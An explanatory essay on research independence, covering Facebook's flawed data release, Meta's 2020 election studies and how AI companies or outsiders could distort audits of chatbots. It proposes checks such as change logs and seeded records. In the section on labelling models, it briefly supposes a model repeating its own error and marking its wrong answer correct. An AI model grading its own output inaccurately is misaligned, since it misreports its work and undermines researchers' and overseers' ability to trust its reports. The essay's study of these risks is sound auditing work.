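In August 2021 Facebook published figures on its most popular posts. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found that they did not match the dataset, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Facebook then admitted that the US data covered only people who had engaged with enough political pages to reveal their leanings (The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, 2021). This left out about half of its US users, which Facebook blamed on a technical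 error. Researchers had used the data for about two years, and some, such as Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, had to add a notice to published work.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) published an addendum to their own paper on the dataset, correcting their estimate of the share of clicks on Facebook links in December 2018 that went to fake news from 10% to 7%. If both halves of the users clicked equally often, the share was about 4% for the half missing from the original data. The error made Facebook look worse than it was, so a deliberate omission is hard to believe.

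Allen and colleagues also had data from an independent panel run by the research company Nielsen, in which fake news drew only 2.5% of the clicks from Facebook. When they kept only the panel's clicks on links that were in Facebook's dataset, the share rose to 7%. So the published rule that a link needed 100 public shares to be included distorted the result more than the accidental loss of half the users did. The same rule can create false trends. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* examined 46 countries from 2017 to 2021 and found nearly identical trends in very different places, because changes to Facebook's feed ranking had altered how many links reached 100 shares.

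### A feed that changed during an experiment

Meta and outside academics ran studies on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Nearly 200,000 people accepted an invitation in their feeds, let the researchers analyse their activity and received five surveys between August and December, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*.

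One experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and had more than 20,000 participants on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram, the Columbia Journalism Review reports. Researchers randomly gave some people a feed that showed the newest posts first and left the others with the usual ranking algorithm. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithm's feed than in the newest-first feed. Guess and colleagues, who published the results in *Science* in 2023, concluded that algorithms might not be the root cause of problems such as growing polarisation.

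*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment. Meta called them "break-glass" measures and used them to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. Using the link dataset, the paper found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than at other times.

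By a rough calculation, the algorithm would have reduced untrustworthy content by 32% without the measures, instead of the published 40.9%. The two periods overlap for 51 of the experiment's 91 days. The calculation assumes that on those days the measures cut the untrustworthy share in the algorithm's feed by 24% and had no effect on the newest-first feed. Without them, the algorithm's share would have been 0.591 / (1 − 0.24 × 51/91), or 68% of the share in the newest-first feed. This mixes two definitions of untrustworthy content, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of false stories after the vote may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

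Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm in use at the time, that their paper had included a caution about this, and that its conclusions stood. Outsiders can't determine how much the measures mattered because they don't know the dates. Meta gave a congressional committee the full dated list, but Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* reports that the public has seen descriptions of only 12 of the 63 measures, in a leaked memo.

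Nothing suggests that Meta took these measures to influence the experiment, since it had an obvious reason to want fewer false stories after a disputed election. Bagchi and colleagues argue only that a company that knows researchers are studying it could take similar measures to improve its image, without having to tell anyone.

The problem affects newer papers from the same project too. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, describe an experiment that removed posts by repeat spreaders of misinformation from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure to those sources fell by about 70% over three months, but none of ten outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims, changed measurably. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu objects in a University of Technology Sydney commentary, *Meta-backed research finds exposure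 to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), that the emergency measures had already cleaned up the comparison group's Facebook. The experiment also removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the experiment shows the effect of a small extra clean-up in unusual months.

### Independence by permission

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the election project as its independent rapporteur. He sat in on about 350 online meetings and judged the research rigorous and trustworthy. But he called the project "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model.

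In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner described the limits on the academics' independence from Meta. They took no money from the company, chose the methods and controlled the write-up. But Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let them design new feed changes to test. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what they knew. In one case, Meta refused a team data on who follows whom. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, and explained that another team was using a different kind.

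Meta also influenced the order of 17 planned papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. The first headlines therefore suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Wagner also gives an innocent explanation, which is that experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals.

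His criteria for independence also apply to the pilot in which Anthropic let three outside groups study Claude's users.

| Wagner's criterion | Meta's 2020 election studies | Anthropic's 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| The company isn't the only funder | Meta paid for the studies; the academics took no money | Anthropic paid for every run on its data |
| Researchers have the raw data | No; they could check the code and watch Meta's staff run it | No; they received grouped results |
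| Researchers can learn how the company's systems work | Partly; staff answered questions but may not have volunteered information | Partly; staff explained the tool and helped adapt the questions |
| Researchers set the priorities | Jointly, with Meta guiding the order of the papers | Each group chose its own questions |

The election researchers still dispute how much control Meta had. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, deny that such studies let companies control how researchers coded their variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* responds that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes the findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures. Both sides may be right about the coding. The academics could choose to study "untrustworthy" sources, but the experiment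 on removing those sources counted one as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it twice.

### What an AI company could shape

AI companies can change a model, or the hidden instructions that guide it (the system prompt), from one week to the next. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT was using official voting data, so an audit of election answers that ran from September to November would have tested two different versions of ChatGPT. Companies also change how they measure. Anthropic disclosed that it had raised its sampling rate and added a new classifier between editions of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. A researcher who compares editions could mistake the effects of such changes for a change in users' behaviour. A company could also change a system prompt in the middle of an audit without disclosing it, and an outsider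 would probably notice only if the answers shifted.

The companies' choice of labelling models is well documented. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares three studies of users' conversations, in which Anthropic labelled the conversations with Claude, OpenAI with GPT-5 mini and Microsoft with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A model that wrongly tells a voter that a registration deadline has passed may repeat the error when labelling the conversation and mark its own answer correct. It is unknown whether this kind of error has biased a published figure in a company's favour. Anthropic warns that Claude's labels tend to exaggerate problems, which would make the company look worse.

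Companies can also select data openly and with good intentions. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral researcher, complains to Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that "there is no independent source to corroborate" the labs' usage reports. She co-leads the AI Observatory, which combined 24,521 conversations from seven datasets. According to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), her team applied Anthropic's filter for work-related use to this collection and found that it would remove 48% of the conversations. Harassment or hate appeared in 27.5% of the removed conversations, compared with 5.66% in Anthropic's analysis. Anthropic replied that its reports follow the specific questions its research teams ask.

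The reply is fair for a report about the economy, and Anthropic's January report also counted personal and educational use. The 48% also comes from a collection that includes WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which differ a lot from Claude's traffic. Still, a work-only sample would badly mislead anyone who used it to judge how often people come across hostile or false material.

It is harder to know what a company has withheld. *The risks of industry influence in tech research* lists burying internal research and publishing selectively among six ways companies influence science. Nothing public suggests that the corrections Anthropic requested in its pilot changed a finding. Even without pressure from Anthropic, its choice of partners could affect the research, because a research group that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid awkward questions.

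A company could also treat an auditor's account differently from other accounts. Reuters found a close parallel in Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of adverts. According to the Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2025), Meta's staff identified the search terms that people in Japan used to find scam adverts, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the suspicious results. Internal documents describe the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta later turned this approach into a "global playbook". A spokesperson denied that the effort was for show and linked the removals to genuine enforcement, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Meta deleted the adverts from its platforms as well as from the archive, so some users benefited. But anyone who estimated the number of scams from those searches would have got too low a figure.

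There appears to be no documented case of an AI company doing this with an assistant. It would be easy, though, because the company can see which account sends the questions. A university's payment details or thousands of election prompts in a day would reveal an audit.

### Planted conversations and published methods

Outsiders can distort the data too. A campaign group seeking press coverage of a surge of interest in its cause could start thousands of conversations about it with an assistant. Anthropic considered such attacks on its own tool, Anthropic Insights, and judged them impractical. It publishes the sampling window only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to act. The planted conversations would also have to be picked at random from a very large volume of traffic, form a large enough group, and pass automated and human review.

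This argument is strong for most subjects but weaker for elections, because anyone can guess when researchers will want to sample. Rare subjects are also easier to inflate. If a service handles 300 million conversations in a month and 0.05% of them, or 150,000, are about postal ballots, someone could double that share by planting 5,000 conversations a day. A network of bots could probably send that many, although the company might detect it.

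Unwanted traffic gets into usage data even when no one is trying to mislead researchers. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* reports that Anthropic's staff found bots using the free version of Claude to write search-engine spam that the company's safety classifiers had missed. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic suspected that many of the riskiest groups of sessions were evaluations, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). A researcher who counted evaluations as ordinary use would overestimate how often people take such risks.

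Publishing a detection method can also help people evade it. Anyone can run the AI-text detector Open Pangram, so a spammer can rewrite a post until the detector labels it human-written. If many did so, the estimated share of AI text could fall while the real share rose. Changing accounts also helps people avoid detection, because an account that lasts a week is unlikely to be caught twice. Rizoiu notes that state-backed influence operations change accounts often enough to stay below Meta's detection thresholds.

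Companies therefore have a good reason to keep some things secret, such as the exact threshold at which an account loses reach or the wording of a trick that defeats a safeguard. Anthropic cited this reason when it hid some of the pilot's results, but it does not treat the method behind its tool as secret.

The argument that disclosure helps spammers is weaker for dates and general descriptions. MINT Research reports that X publishes a version of its ranking code with a log of changes. According to the log, X began testing a boost on 10 July 2026 for likely replies between people who follow each other, set it at 20 on 13 July and cut it to 15 on 24 July. This is more detail than most studies need. Companies that don't want to help spammers could publish such a log a few months late, or give it to vetted researchers in confidence. Meta's list of emergency measures from 2020 would probably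 not help spammers now.

### Checks a researcher can run

**Researchers can match the data against an independent source.** Giglietto needed only a public report to find Facebook's error, and Allen and colleagues used a panel to show what the threshold did. For an AI assistant, a researcher could ask OpenAI how many visits ChatGPT sent to 20 newspapers in one week and compare the answer with the newspapers' own server logs. The two won't match exactly, since the logs miss some visitors, but a much larger gap for one newspaper than for the others would need an explanation.

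She can check for special treatment similarly, by sending the same questions from her institution's account and from new accounts that volunteers opened. Suppose she sends 300 questions by each route, and 5% of the answers to the institution and 10% of the answers to the volunteers are wrong. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. She should send the questions in the same hours and from the same country, because companies also test new features on random groups of users.

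**Researchers should ask for a dated log of changes.** For an AI assistant, the log should record each new model version, system prompt change, search change and new safety filter, with the share of users affected. The agreement should require the company to report emergency changes too. Researchers can then analyse the days before and after a change separately. If Meta had given its academic partners such a log, they could have reported the effect of the newest-first feed separately for the weeks before and after the election.

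The researcher should **register the analysis beforehand**, recording her questions, measures and exclusions before she sees any results, so that neither she nor the company can later pick the version that looks best. The company can learn what she will measure from a public plan, as Courthouse News notes about the 2020 experiments, so she can have the registry keep the plan sealed until data collection ends. Sealing it won't help if the company is her partner and has to approve the design, which makes the log of changes more important. The plan should also set the order of publication, since that was one of the ways Meta influenced the election project.

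**Seed known records.** The researcher puts records into the system whose number and content she knows, then checks how many come back. If a share m of such records goes missing at random, the chance that all k of them return is:

$$P(\text{all return}) = (1 - m)^k$$

This check would have easily caught Facebook's error. Half the US users were missing, so the chance that ten randomly chosen users were all in the data was about one in 1,000. Facebook's staff could have run the check without showing anyone a user's record. If 300 seeded records all appeared in the data, a researcher could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar records were missing. The seeded records must resemble those of ordinary users, though. Test accounts that followed many political pages would all have appeared in Facebook's data, so they would not have revealed the error.

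Seeds placed in live traffic would almost never reach the sample in Anthropic Insights. If Anthropic drew 250,000 conversations from 300 million, the sample would include fewer than one of 1,000 seeds on average. The researcher should instead ask the staff to add artificial conversations after drawing the sample. If she wrote 200 about postal ballots and the count rose by only 150, she would know that the tool misses about a quarter of such questions. She should also publish the number of seeds and subtract them from the results so that they don't distort her findings.

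A paper should state what share of records the company removed, why it removed them, and how far the removals could change the result. If a company hides 4% of conversations, and 3% of all conversations are visibly about elections, the true share about elections lies between 3% and 7%. The researcher should also list the requests the company refused and the questions it reworded or dropped, and publish any corrections it asked for beside her original wording. Readers can then judge whether the company corrected a description of its software or softened a finding.
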